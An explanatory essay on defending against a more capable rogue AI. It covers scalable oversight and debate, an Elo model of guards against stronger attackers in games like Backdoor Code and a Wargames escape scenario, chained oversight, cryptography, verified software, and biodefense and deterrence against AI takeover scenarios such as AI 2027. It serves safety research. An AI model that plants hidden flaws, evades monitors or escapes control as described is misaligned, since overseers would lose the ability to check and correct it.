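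The amount of judging may be a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of pieces the judge must examine grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so each doubling of the question adds a fixed number of pieces. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out a different gap. The PSPACE result shows that a judge could certify the right answer, but it doesn't show that training would teach a model to find it.

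### Whether evaluation is easier in general

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and managers can assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working. If the same is true of AI safety research, people can leave most of the research to AI and spend their own time evaluating it.

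His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet two separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and they agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highest. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would still agree about 63% of the time, because both would reject most papers, so the 77% is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, and reviewers with the same training may miss the same flaws.

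John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, disputes the rule in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He suspects that his main disagreement with Paul Christiano is about whether checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, delegation works almost everywhere. Wentworth thinks many of the goods in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator, desk and water bottle, are worse than they could be in ways he never noticed as a buyer. An AI system doing research for people could likewise produce work that is good on every point they thought to check and bad on others.

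This example shows that checking can be hard, but not that it is harder than producing. A buyer who fails to notice a bad refrigerator would do much worse at designing one. Leike can therefore be right that checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth is right that buyers miss a lot. Wentworth's point matters more for defenders who lag, because they need checks that are easy enough for their own AI. A task that takes the leading system a year may be ten times easier to check than to do, and still be too hard for AI that is six months behind to check.

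The argument from computer science also doesn't settle whether checking work is generally easier than doing it. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show how many real problems are like that. Checking can also be harder than doing the work. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

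Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than verifying it, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. Buyers can't judge nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor ones. Two of his exceptions apply directly to a rogue system. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. And if reviewers are afraid to run code because it might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

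Critics can restore some of the advantage. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike notes that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program but much better at confirming a bug that another model points out. One valid report is enough to reject the program, so defenders don't have to understand all of it. But if the critic reports nothing, the program may be safe, or the critic may not be good enough to find the bugs.

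The rule is least convincing in three areas:

- **Long-range plans.** Wei's example is an unusual diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A national plan for defending against AI has the same problem, and a rogue system could act before the results come in.
- **Research strategy.** *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* treats evaluation as a central difficulty in handing safety research to AI, and argues that some parts of the research are easier to evaluate than others. An experiment with a clear score is easier to judge than a decision about which problem is worth five years.
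- **Vague specifications.** A firm that orders software "without security holes" would have to write down exactly what counts as a hole before anyone could verify it. That can take as much work as writing the software.

Leike's more recent view gives the second item some support. He has since moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult tasks without clear right answers, though his team focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to add. He is nonetheless more optimistic about AI safety than ever, because he thinks people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can read. But once models act in ways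 that people can't follow, he expects many current methods to stop working as they do now. Defenders facing a rogue system well ahead of them would already be at that point.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Measuring how fast checking fails as the gap grows requires a scale for the gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use Elo ratings, which come from chess. They model oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a stronger player who tries to defeat it. They call the stronger player Houdini; "attacker" will do here. If the guard has rating G and the attacker has rating A, the guard wins with probability

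1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A guard 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers rated each model's general ability separately from its skill at a particular game. For general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. For skill, they had the models play each other and gave each one a rating as a guard and another as an attacker. They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a player is hopeless and small improvements don't help. Above it, skill rises in a straight line with ability until, at a second level, the player has mastered the game and gains nothing more. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw. The models' results followed this pattern in a simple counting game.

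Four other games stood in for real oversight. The last column gives the estimated chance that the guard succeeds against an attacker 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the guard does | Who gains from more general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | The guard; debaters hardly at all | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, finds the hidden killer by discussion and voting | Both, but guards more | 13.5% |
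| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden flaw planted in a program | Both, but attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | The guard; the attacker hardly at all | 9.4% |

The judge in Debate is right 51.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. That figure isn't comparable with the much lower percentages in the other games, where guards who act at random almost never win.

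Engels and colleagues estimated these figures for a 400-point gap by extending lines fitted to results from models that scored between 1103 and 1377 on the Arena scale, a spread of 274 points. They also allowed the guard's side the best number of intermediate steps in the chain described below. The models were early ones, the attackers were told to act as attackers, and in Wargames they only described what they would do. The differences between the games are probably more informative than the percentages.

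A simplified version of the model shows where the differences come from. Let the guard's *lead* be how far its rating exceeds the attacker's when both have the same general ability. Let s be the number of rating points that an attacker gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. Against an attacker with a general advantage of D points, the guard's margin is

lead − s × D

To win 90% of the time, the guard needs a margin of about 380 points, so the largest general gap it can tolerate is (lead − 380) / s. With a lead of 580 points, that gap is 200 points if s is 1 and 400 points if s is 0.5. If attackers gain nothing from being smarter, the gap doesn't matter. This is the tolerable lag for a single check, measured in points instead of months, and it depends as much on the task as on the guard.

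In Wargames, s was close to zero, so the low success rate probably reflects a game that favors the attacker from the start. In Backdoor Code, guards had the advantage against attackers of equal ability, but attackers improved faster as they got smarter, mainly because more of their planted flaws worked. Working flaws from smarter attackers were no more likely to get past the guard than those from weaker attackers. This is mildly encouraging for checkers, though Engels and colleagues warn that the planted flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

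They conclude that designers of oversight should look for tasks where the guard has the advantage when both sides are equally able, and where extra intelligence helps the guard more than the attacker. Defenders can sometimes choose the task. For example, a software firm can require a proof along with the code, and a bank can refuse any payment that lacks a simple supporting record.

### Newer tests with wider gaps

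Elasky and colleagues tested debate with much stronger models in 2026. One model solved a problem and argued for its answer, and a copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the solver argue alone. The problems were programming tasks and abstract visual puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. The table shows the gain in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and wrong ones.

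| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4, within the noise |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2, within the noise |

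The first pair has the widest gap. If each solved puzzle counts as a win, the two solve rates differ by about 430 Elo points, though a gap on one set of puzzles isn't the same as a gap in general ability. The judge still gained a lot from the critic.

So debate can help even when the gap is wide. Based on only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that it helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairs that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked far less once they had a critic. In the other three, the critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

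The experiment also gave the judge a critic as strong as the solver, which a lagging defender may not have. Each model argued for the answer it thought correct, so the judge was catching honest mistakes, not deception. In earlier experiments, some participants had to defend false answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in those experiments were less accurate with a single adviser who was assigned the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols of this kind in production.

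### A chain of trusted generations

If a model can check only models slightly stronger than itself, defenders might still check a much stronger one in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If that model passes, people trust it to check the next, and so on up to the strongest system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It would let people who understand only today's models end up with trustworthy models that are far more capable.

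Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the chain holds is the product of the chances at each step. Take the simplest case, in which guards and attackers both gain one rating point per point of general ability. With n equal steps across a total gap of D, the chain succeeds with probability

[1 + 10^((D/n − lead)/400)]^(−n)

More steps make each check easier but add more checks that can fail. The table works this out for a gap of 800 points.

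| Steps | Guard has an 800-point lead at equal ability | Guard has no lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 87% | 0.03% |

With the large lead, where the guard beats an attacker of equal ability 99 times in 100, four steps turn an even chance into a good one. Without a lead, the guard loses half the time even against its equal, so every extra step lowers its chances, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best. A chain can therefore help only if the check already favors the guard. It is of little use for checking research strategy if a model can't reliably judge the strategy of a system no smarter than itself.

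Even an 88% success rate is poor when failure could mean a takeover, since oversight would fail about one time in eight. The cumulative risk also grows with each round. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life" as the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each round of oversight has a 5% risk of permanent failure, the half-life is about 13.5 rounds. That is a little over three years with one round every three months, or about six months if progress speeds up and a new generation arrives every two weeks.

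The calculation treats failures at different steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound the errors. Errors probably would compound if one generation trained the next. The second model might miss a flaw in the third that it had also missed in itself, and a model with secret aims of its own could pass them on.

The chain also needs every generation in between. Developers who build and check each model in turn have them, but a bank or an army that trails by several generations doesn't, unless the developer shares the intermediate models. Without them, it has to check the leading system across the whole gap at once. If a developer skips the check on one generation, it has no reason to trust any later one, because the unchecked model would be used to check the next. Fast progress makes it tempting to skip a check anyway, to save two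 weeks for example.

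## Cryptography and formally verified software

A guard model that checks a stronger model's work fails more often as the capability gap grows. Encryption and mathematical proofs about software mostly avoid this problem. They are the clearest capability-independent defenses because their protection comes from mathematics, not the defender's skill. Their guarantees still have conditions, and a more capable attacker can look for ways to break those conditions instead of the mathematics.

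### The one-time pad

The one-time pad gives the strongest guarantee in cryptography. The sender and receiver share a secret key, a string of random letters as long as the message. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and going back to A after Z. The receiver subtracts the key to get the message back.

Suppose an army sends the order HOLD with the key QXFB. The encrypted text is XLQE. A rogue system that intercepts it can try all 456,976 four-letter keys and will learn nothing. QXFB turns the text into HOLD, but LXVA turns it into MOVE, and every other four-letter message also has exactly one key that produces it. Since all the keys were equally likely,

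P(message | encrypted text) = P(message)

and the interceptor knows no more about the order than before. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s. Cryptographers call the guarantee information-theoretic, because the information an attacker would need is simply not in the text. For this one task, the tolerable lag is infinite.

The proof that a one-time pad is secure requires a key that is random, secret, as long as the message and never used again. In the 1940s a Soviet manufacturer duplicated some pads, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of the messages sent with them. The pad hides only a message's content, so an eavesdropper can still see when it was sent and roughly how long it was. The receiver also needs a separate method to confirm that nobody altered it.

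The one-time pad is rare mainly because its key is hard to deliver. To send a terabyte of data securely, a bank must first deliver a terabyte of key by another secure route, such as a courier with a disk. A rogue system that can't read the message might target the courier, the device that generates the key, or the clerk who reads the decrypted text.

### Ciphers with short keys

Nearly all encrypted traffic relies on ciphers that protect a lot of data with a short key. AES, the standard that many banks and governments use, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, so the cipher is only computationally secure, meaning that breaking it would take an impossible amount of computing.

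A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tests a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If speed doubles every two weeks, defenders with a three-month lag would face a system 64 times as fast, which would still need about 170 billion years. Six extra bits of key length would cancel that advantage, because each bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no work for the user. A six-month lag would give the attacker a 4,000-fold advantage, which twelve extra bits would cancel.

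This arithmetic assumes that the attacker has to guess, which nobody has proved. An attacker can usually test a guessed key quickly, so finding the key is an NP problem. If P equals NP, there is a faster way than guessing to break every cipher with a short key, at least in theory. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that any particular cipher is secure. People trust AES mainly because researchers have tried to break it since the late 1990s and failed. Their failure is good evidence that human codebreakers can't break AES, but weaker evidence that a system better at mathematics couldn't.

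Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secure connection, depends on the difficulty of specific mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers. A large quantum computer could factor them, so governments have been choosing replacements. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a candidate called SIKE that had survived several years of public scrutiny. Their attack relied on a theorem from 1997 and broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Breaking SIKE had required a new insight, and a more capable AI system might supply insights of this kind.

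A rogue system that had such an insight could keep it secret. It could also read messages it had recorded years earlier, except those sent with a one-time pad, which stay secret forever. Defenders can hedge by combining two ciphers based on different mathematical problems, so an attacker has to break both. The attacker may well have easier targets, such as the computers that store the keys, the software that uses them, and the employees who can open the files.

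### Software with a proof

To formally verify software, engineers write a specification, which states in a precise language what the program should do, and then prove that the code meets it. A computer checks the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the whole machine, and a microkernel keeps that core as small as possible. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes proofs that the C code implements its specification, that the binary code the machine runs matches the C code, and that the kernel enforces its access rules. A program without permission to read another program's memory can't get in through a mistake in the proved code. According to the seL4 project, correctness also rules out whole classes of error, such as buffer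 overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where something could still go wrong:

- **Unproved code.** On ARM processors, about 340 lines of low-level code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel lie outside the main proof.
- **Hardware.** The processor has to work as the engineers modeled it, and nobody may have tampered with it.
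- **Devices with direct access to memory.** A disk or network controller could overwrite the kernel, so engineers have to verify its driver as well or leave the device out.
- **Timing.** The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover what a program can infer from how long operations take.

The seL4 team considers these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than an error in checking the proof. A short, explicit list of assumptions lets defenders focus their inspections on a few small things instead of thousands of lines of code.

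The specification can also be wrong. Suppose a bank proves that its payment program never sends money without an authorized employee's approval. The program meets that specification even when a rogue system has deceived the employee. Most programs that run on a verified kernel are also unverified themselves, and an attacker can bribe an administrator who has full access.

### What verification costs

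Such proofs have been too expensive for most software. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the kernel's design, documentation, code and proof took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, or one person-year for every 350 lines. The group thinks it could do it again in under 10. Microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the seL4 team's blog, gives a cost of less than $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. A similar kernel without a proof had cost a third to half as much.

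The proofs are also much longer than the code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) puts the whole seL4 proof development at about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Updating the proofs for one new kernel feature took about a person-year. Donaldson also cites a study of large verification projects, including seL4, suggesting that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement to be proved.

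Alastair Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had largely given up on proofs for large programs and turned to randomized testing. He now thinks AI may make such proofs practical, and describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change. He had never used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but with AI he made rapid progress on a sizeable proof. Language models suit this work because a wrong proof wastes only time. He cites growing evidence that they can repair proofs after the code changes, which would make maintenance cheaper. But he gives no cost per line, so it's unclear from his account how much cheaper a kernel like seL4 would be now.

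Results on seL4 itself are more mixed. Projects such as *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* are building AI provers for it, but general models have struggled. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem after about a minute of reasoning. They recognized the setting but misused one of its standard proof commands. These were short attempts at one theorem by models that have since been overtaken, so they are weak evidence about the limit of what AI can do.

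Donaldson is now working on Keystone, a project to build verified software for running large language models. It has funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, whose call for proposals says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This approach could help defenders who lag, because they could accept a proof from a more capable model without trusting it, even if that model is the leading system. They would still have to write the specification themselves or check it closely.

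AI has already made a weaker form of assurance than formal verification much faster to get. Memory-safe languages such as Rust are designed so that the compiler rejects common errors in handling memory, but engineers have long avoided moving old programs to them because rewriting takes so much time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner used up to about 64 copies of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at once. One copy wrote each change and at least two others checked it for faults. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

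| | seL4 | Bun in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 8,700 lines of C | 535,496 lines of Zig |
| Effort | About 25 person-years, including research and tools | 11 days, with one engineer supervising AI |
| Cost per line | Under $400, excluding one-off tools and libraries | About $0.31 in AI use at list prices |
| Evidence that it works | Machine-checked proof of a specification | Compiler checks and over a million test assertions |

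The two costs per line aren't directly comparable, because porting code to Rust doesn't prove that it is correct. The Rust compiler can rule out certain memory errors, but it can't check whether Bun does what it is supposed to do. Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a line that looked almost identical in both languages ran in every Zig build but was left out of the finished Rust program, which therefore skipped a necessary step. The compiler also can't enforce all of its memory rules in the "unsafe" blocks that make up about 4% of the Rust code, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries.

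The port nevertheless fixed 128 bugs in the previous release, many of them probably the kind attackers look for. At seL4's cost of $400 per line, proving a program of Bun's size would cost over $200 million, and probably more because proofs tend to grow faster than the programs they cover. Until AI lowers that cost, defenders will probably reserve proofs for small, critical parts and use safer languages for the rest. Users still have to install the new versions, which can be slow.

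### Do structural defenses gain value as attackers improve?

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues formally that they do. Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, wrote it about AI agents in finance. By structural defense they mean removing a dangerous ability altogether, such as by revoking the credential that lets an agent move money. They don't model proofs about code, though a proof that a program can never take some action would have a similar effect.

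The model makes these assumptions:

- The attacker's capability grows at a constant rate g.
- To limit harm that people can undo, defenders need detection capacity in proportion to the attacker's capability, and a unit of capacity always costs the same.
- Detection does nothing against harm that people can't undo.
- Removing an ability costs a fixed sum once and then works against every future attacker.
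- Future costs count for less, at a discount rate r that is higher than g.

If matching the attacker costs k per year at the start, it costs k × e^(gt) after t years. Adding up all the years, with later ones discounted, gives

total cost of detection = k / (r − g)

which grows without limit as g approaches r. The cost of removal doesn't depend on g. The table uses Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values, with k at 0.5, r at 0.1 and a removal cost of 2.

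| Attacker's growth rate (g) | Cost of detection | Removal cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.0375 | 8 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.09 | 50 | 4% |

A defender's budget of 8 doesn't cover full detection once g exceeds 0.0375. Nagaraj and Lee stress that detection limits harm that people can undo, while removal prevents one kind that they can't. Detection is therefore still needed against a fast attacker, but defenders have to accept some harm they can no longer limit and spend what they have on preventing the worst.

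At current rates of AI progress, the assumption that r is higher than g looks false. If capability doubles every four months, g is about 2.1 per year, while ordinary discount rates are a few percent. The total cost of detection would be infinite if this growth continued forever, but no trend does, so the comparison only makes sense over a limited period. It is also unclear whether catching a system that can complete tasks twice as long takes twice as much detection.

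A more serious problem for defenders who lag is that the model leaves out improvement in the defender's own capability, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, so detection never gets cheaper. If better defensive AI makes each unit of detection cheaper at a rate h, the total cost becomes k / (r + h − g). When h equals g, that total stays the same however fast the attacker improves. Structural defenses therefore gain value over detection when attackers improve faster than defenders do, for example while a leading developer's feedback loop is running and its rivals have none. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a similar result in a different model. The expected number of exposed flaws doesn't change when AI speeds up attack and defense equally, but it rises sharply when only attackers use AI.

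Removal also works only for abilities that people can do without. A bank can stop an AI agent from making large transfers, but it can't stop making transfers. For everything it has to keep, it can only make attacks harder. Nagaraj and Lee model this as a risk proportional to

attacker's capability × e^(−θP)

where P is the amount of protection and θ is how well each unit works. Every doubling of the attacker's capability then calls for the same additional amount of protection, just as it calls for one more bit of key against guessing. But they prove that the cost of this protection becomes negligible compared with detection, as g approaches r, only if a more capable attacker finds no new kinds of target. If it does find them, the cost levels off at a fixed proportion of the cost of detection.

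New targets do appear in software. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in processors from most major manufacturers that can leak secrets through timing. The seL4 proofs remained valid, but they had never covered timing.

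## Physical protection, disease control and deterrence

Some physical defenses, like formal proofs about software, work without recognizing or predicting the attack. A relief valve on a boiler opens at a set pressure whatever the control software commands. An air filter catches small particles whether they carry measles or a virus that nobody has seen before, and a more capable attacking AI doesn't help those particles get through.

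### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI. In its darker ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and in 2030 kills almost everyone, mainly with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that the killing would be so easy. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, which would require medicine to have improved enormously for everyone.

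Buterin discusses the three tools that would let the AI win: biology, hacking and persuasion. Against disease, he proposes better ventilation, air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, tests that detect infection within hours, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He also wants sensors that read the genetic sequences of viruses in the environment, because common PCR tests detect only sequences their makers already know.

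On hacking, he expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with AI that is good at finding bugs can remove them before releasing a program. He concedes that, in the short term, an attacker would find many bugs if no one else had such AI. His trend line for falling bug rates is weak evidence, because it comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. He also thinks the remaining bugs will mostly come from code that isn't critical or from the difficulty of stating what people want, and that neither problem affects systems that keep people alive. The last claim is doubtful, since a hospital's software also has complicated requirements.

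To protect people from a super-persuader, he wants each person to have an AI that is loyal to them and runs on their own device. The super-persuader would then face a person plus "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf". It might be enough to equip only politicians, civil servants and the other people who make the most important decisions.

For defenders who lag, the most important step in Buterin's argument is his claim that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that AI will transform the economy for the attacker while defenders still have only today's building trade. But the second-strongest AI also needs factories, money and permission from building owners. In the scenario, the strongest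 AI systems have already merged, so the second-strongest independent system might be far behind.

### When an outbreak dies out

Epidemiologists measure how readily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Call it R₀ when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If measures cut transmission by a fraction c, the number falls to

R = R₀ × (1 − c)

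and the outbreak shrinks whenever R is below 1.

Suppose each case infects 6 others, and protective measures cut transmission by 90%, to 0.6. A hundred cases then infect 60 people, who infect 36, and the outbreak ends after a total of 100 / (1 − 0.6), or 250 cases. The same formula applies to a natural pathogen and to one designed by a superintelligence. The designer can change the result only by changing the number of initial cases, how many people each case infects, or how much the measures cut transmission. The measures reduce spread between people, but they do less to protect the first hundred if the attacker infected them directly.

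| Starting number (R₀) | Number after a 90% cut | Cut needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 18 | 1.8 | 94% |

A 90% cut in transmission therefore fails to shrink an outbreak in which each case would otherwise infect 10 people, because each case still infects one. Above 10, the outbreak grows. Most known respiratory diseases are well below 10, but the usual estimates for measles are 12 to 18.

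Buterin thinks his measures together could cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. He suggests a factor of 4 from cleaner air, 3 from people quarantining as soon as they learn they are infected, and 1.5 from a modest boost to airway immunity, which multiply to 18. He concludes that even measles could no longer spread, which is true near the top of his range but not at a factor of 10.

The multiplication also assumes that each measure works everywhere. Suppose the filters and lamps cut transmission fourfold in the buildings that have them, but a fifth of transmission happens in homes, cars and buses without them. The remaining transmission is 0.8 / 4 + 0.2 = 0.4 of the original, so cleaner air contributes a factor of 2.5 instead of 4, and the total reduction falls from 18-fold to about 11-fold. Even if filters stopped all transmission in the treated buildings, a starting reproduction number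 of 6 would leave each case infecting 1.2 others elsewhere, and the outbreak would grow unless other measures helped. Defenders may gain more from putting ordinary filters in more places than from buying better ones.

A capable designer could try to raise the starting number, or make a disease that spreads before people feel ill. Quarantine then depends on tests that find infections without waiting for symptoms, which is why Buterin stresses passive testing. He estimates that quarantine contributes a factor of 3, so if the tests missed a new disease entirely, the combined factor would fall from 18 to 6.

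### Evidence for filters, lamps, masks and early warning

Buterin offers his three factors as rough estimates and cites no trials or costs for them. Some of the measures have been tested, however. In a trial that Rod Escombe and colleagues reported in 2009, guinea pigs breathed air from a hospital ward in Lima where patients had tuberculosis. About 35% of the animals became infected when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling were on. That reduction is close to Buterin's factor of 4, but the trial covered only one disease in one building.

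Earlier trials in schools show why coverage matters. Around 1940, William Wells and colleagues put ultraviolet lamps in classrooms near Philadelphia and saw much less measles during an epidemic. Later trials in rural New York found little benefit. A common explanation is that the children also infected each other on crowded school buses, where the lamps couldn't help.

Masks protect people wherever they go. An American N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of test particles, but air leaks around the edges, so workplace rules in the US assume that a properly fitted one cuts the wearer's exposure to about a tenth. A disposable N95 costs roughly a dollar in normal times. Reusable masks cost more but last much longer. If they cost $30 each, a stock for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, which is small next to the cost of a pandemic. A stock is useful only if workers get the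 masks before they are infected and wear them properly.

Early detection gives defenders time to hand out protective supplies. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors there had reported any cases of paralysis, and the government offered young children an extra vaccine dose. Those scientists were looking for polio, whereas finding an unknown virus requires reading all the genetic material in a sample and deciding which of it is dangerous. The quality of the defenders' AI matters for that task.

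*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that biology favors attackers because cures lag behind new diseases. Air filters, germicidal lamps and masks are the best answer to this problem because, unlike vaccines and drugs, people can use them before anyone knows what the disease is.

### What the countermeasures depend on

Buterin says the collective measures work only under three conditions. The leading AI must not control the forces that provide physical security everywhere, it must not be able to hack every country's defenses at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold. If every police force and army bought its systems from one company, compromising that company could disarm them all.

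He expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous even with every measure in place. But he argues that a high chance of the attack partly failing would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking at all. Deterring an attack is much easier than defeating one, and this makes filters part of deterrence.

Kokotajlo (2025), in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that careful preparation by a friendly rival AI could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. He still thinks people would be in a grim position if the stronger AI had the trust of both the company that built it and the American government. He doubts that defenders several months behind could cope or keep it from sabotaging their countermeasures.

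In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski objects that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of. That is a serious objection to planning against one scenario. It has less force against a filter, which covers every airborne disease but does nothing about attacks that don't travel through the air. Buterin sets aside mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), saying only that neither allows a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against them.

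Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping advanced AI, doubts that people would build the defenses in time. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI had encouraged, and notes that governments didn't shut down risky virus research even after Covid-19. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who have ties to the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, similarly report a deep historical reluctance to spend scarce money on threats that may never materialize. If they are right, an AI that could fit filters in every building would not be enough, because people would still have to decide to order them.

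Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much to rely on passive protection. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it is feasible. But societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armor all day. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, so the most powerful systems themselves have to be safe.

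### Retaliation by the weaker side

Defenders who can't block an attack may still be able to punish it. Their retaliatory force can be weaker than the attacker's, as long as enough of it would survive the attack to do damage the attacker won't accept. Nuclear strategists call this a second-strike capability, and it has let countries with small arsenals deter much stronger ones.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how this works. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

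V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

The table takes a strike that costs 1 and retaliation that costs 1,000.

| Chance that the first strike succeeds (π) | Smallest prize worth attacking for |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,002 |
| 90% | 112 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

Cutting the risk that a strike fails from 10% to 1% cuts the prize needed to justify it about tenfold. Below 1%, the prize falls more slowly because it must always cover the cost of the strike itself. A weaker state can therefore deter an attack without being confident that its weapons would survive, as long as the attacker remains unsure of destroying them. Better AI can remove the attacker's doubt, so a lag could end deterrence even if the weaker state has lost no weapons.

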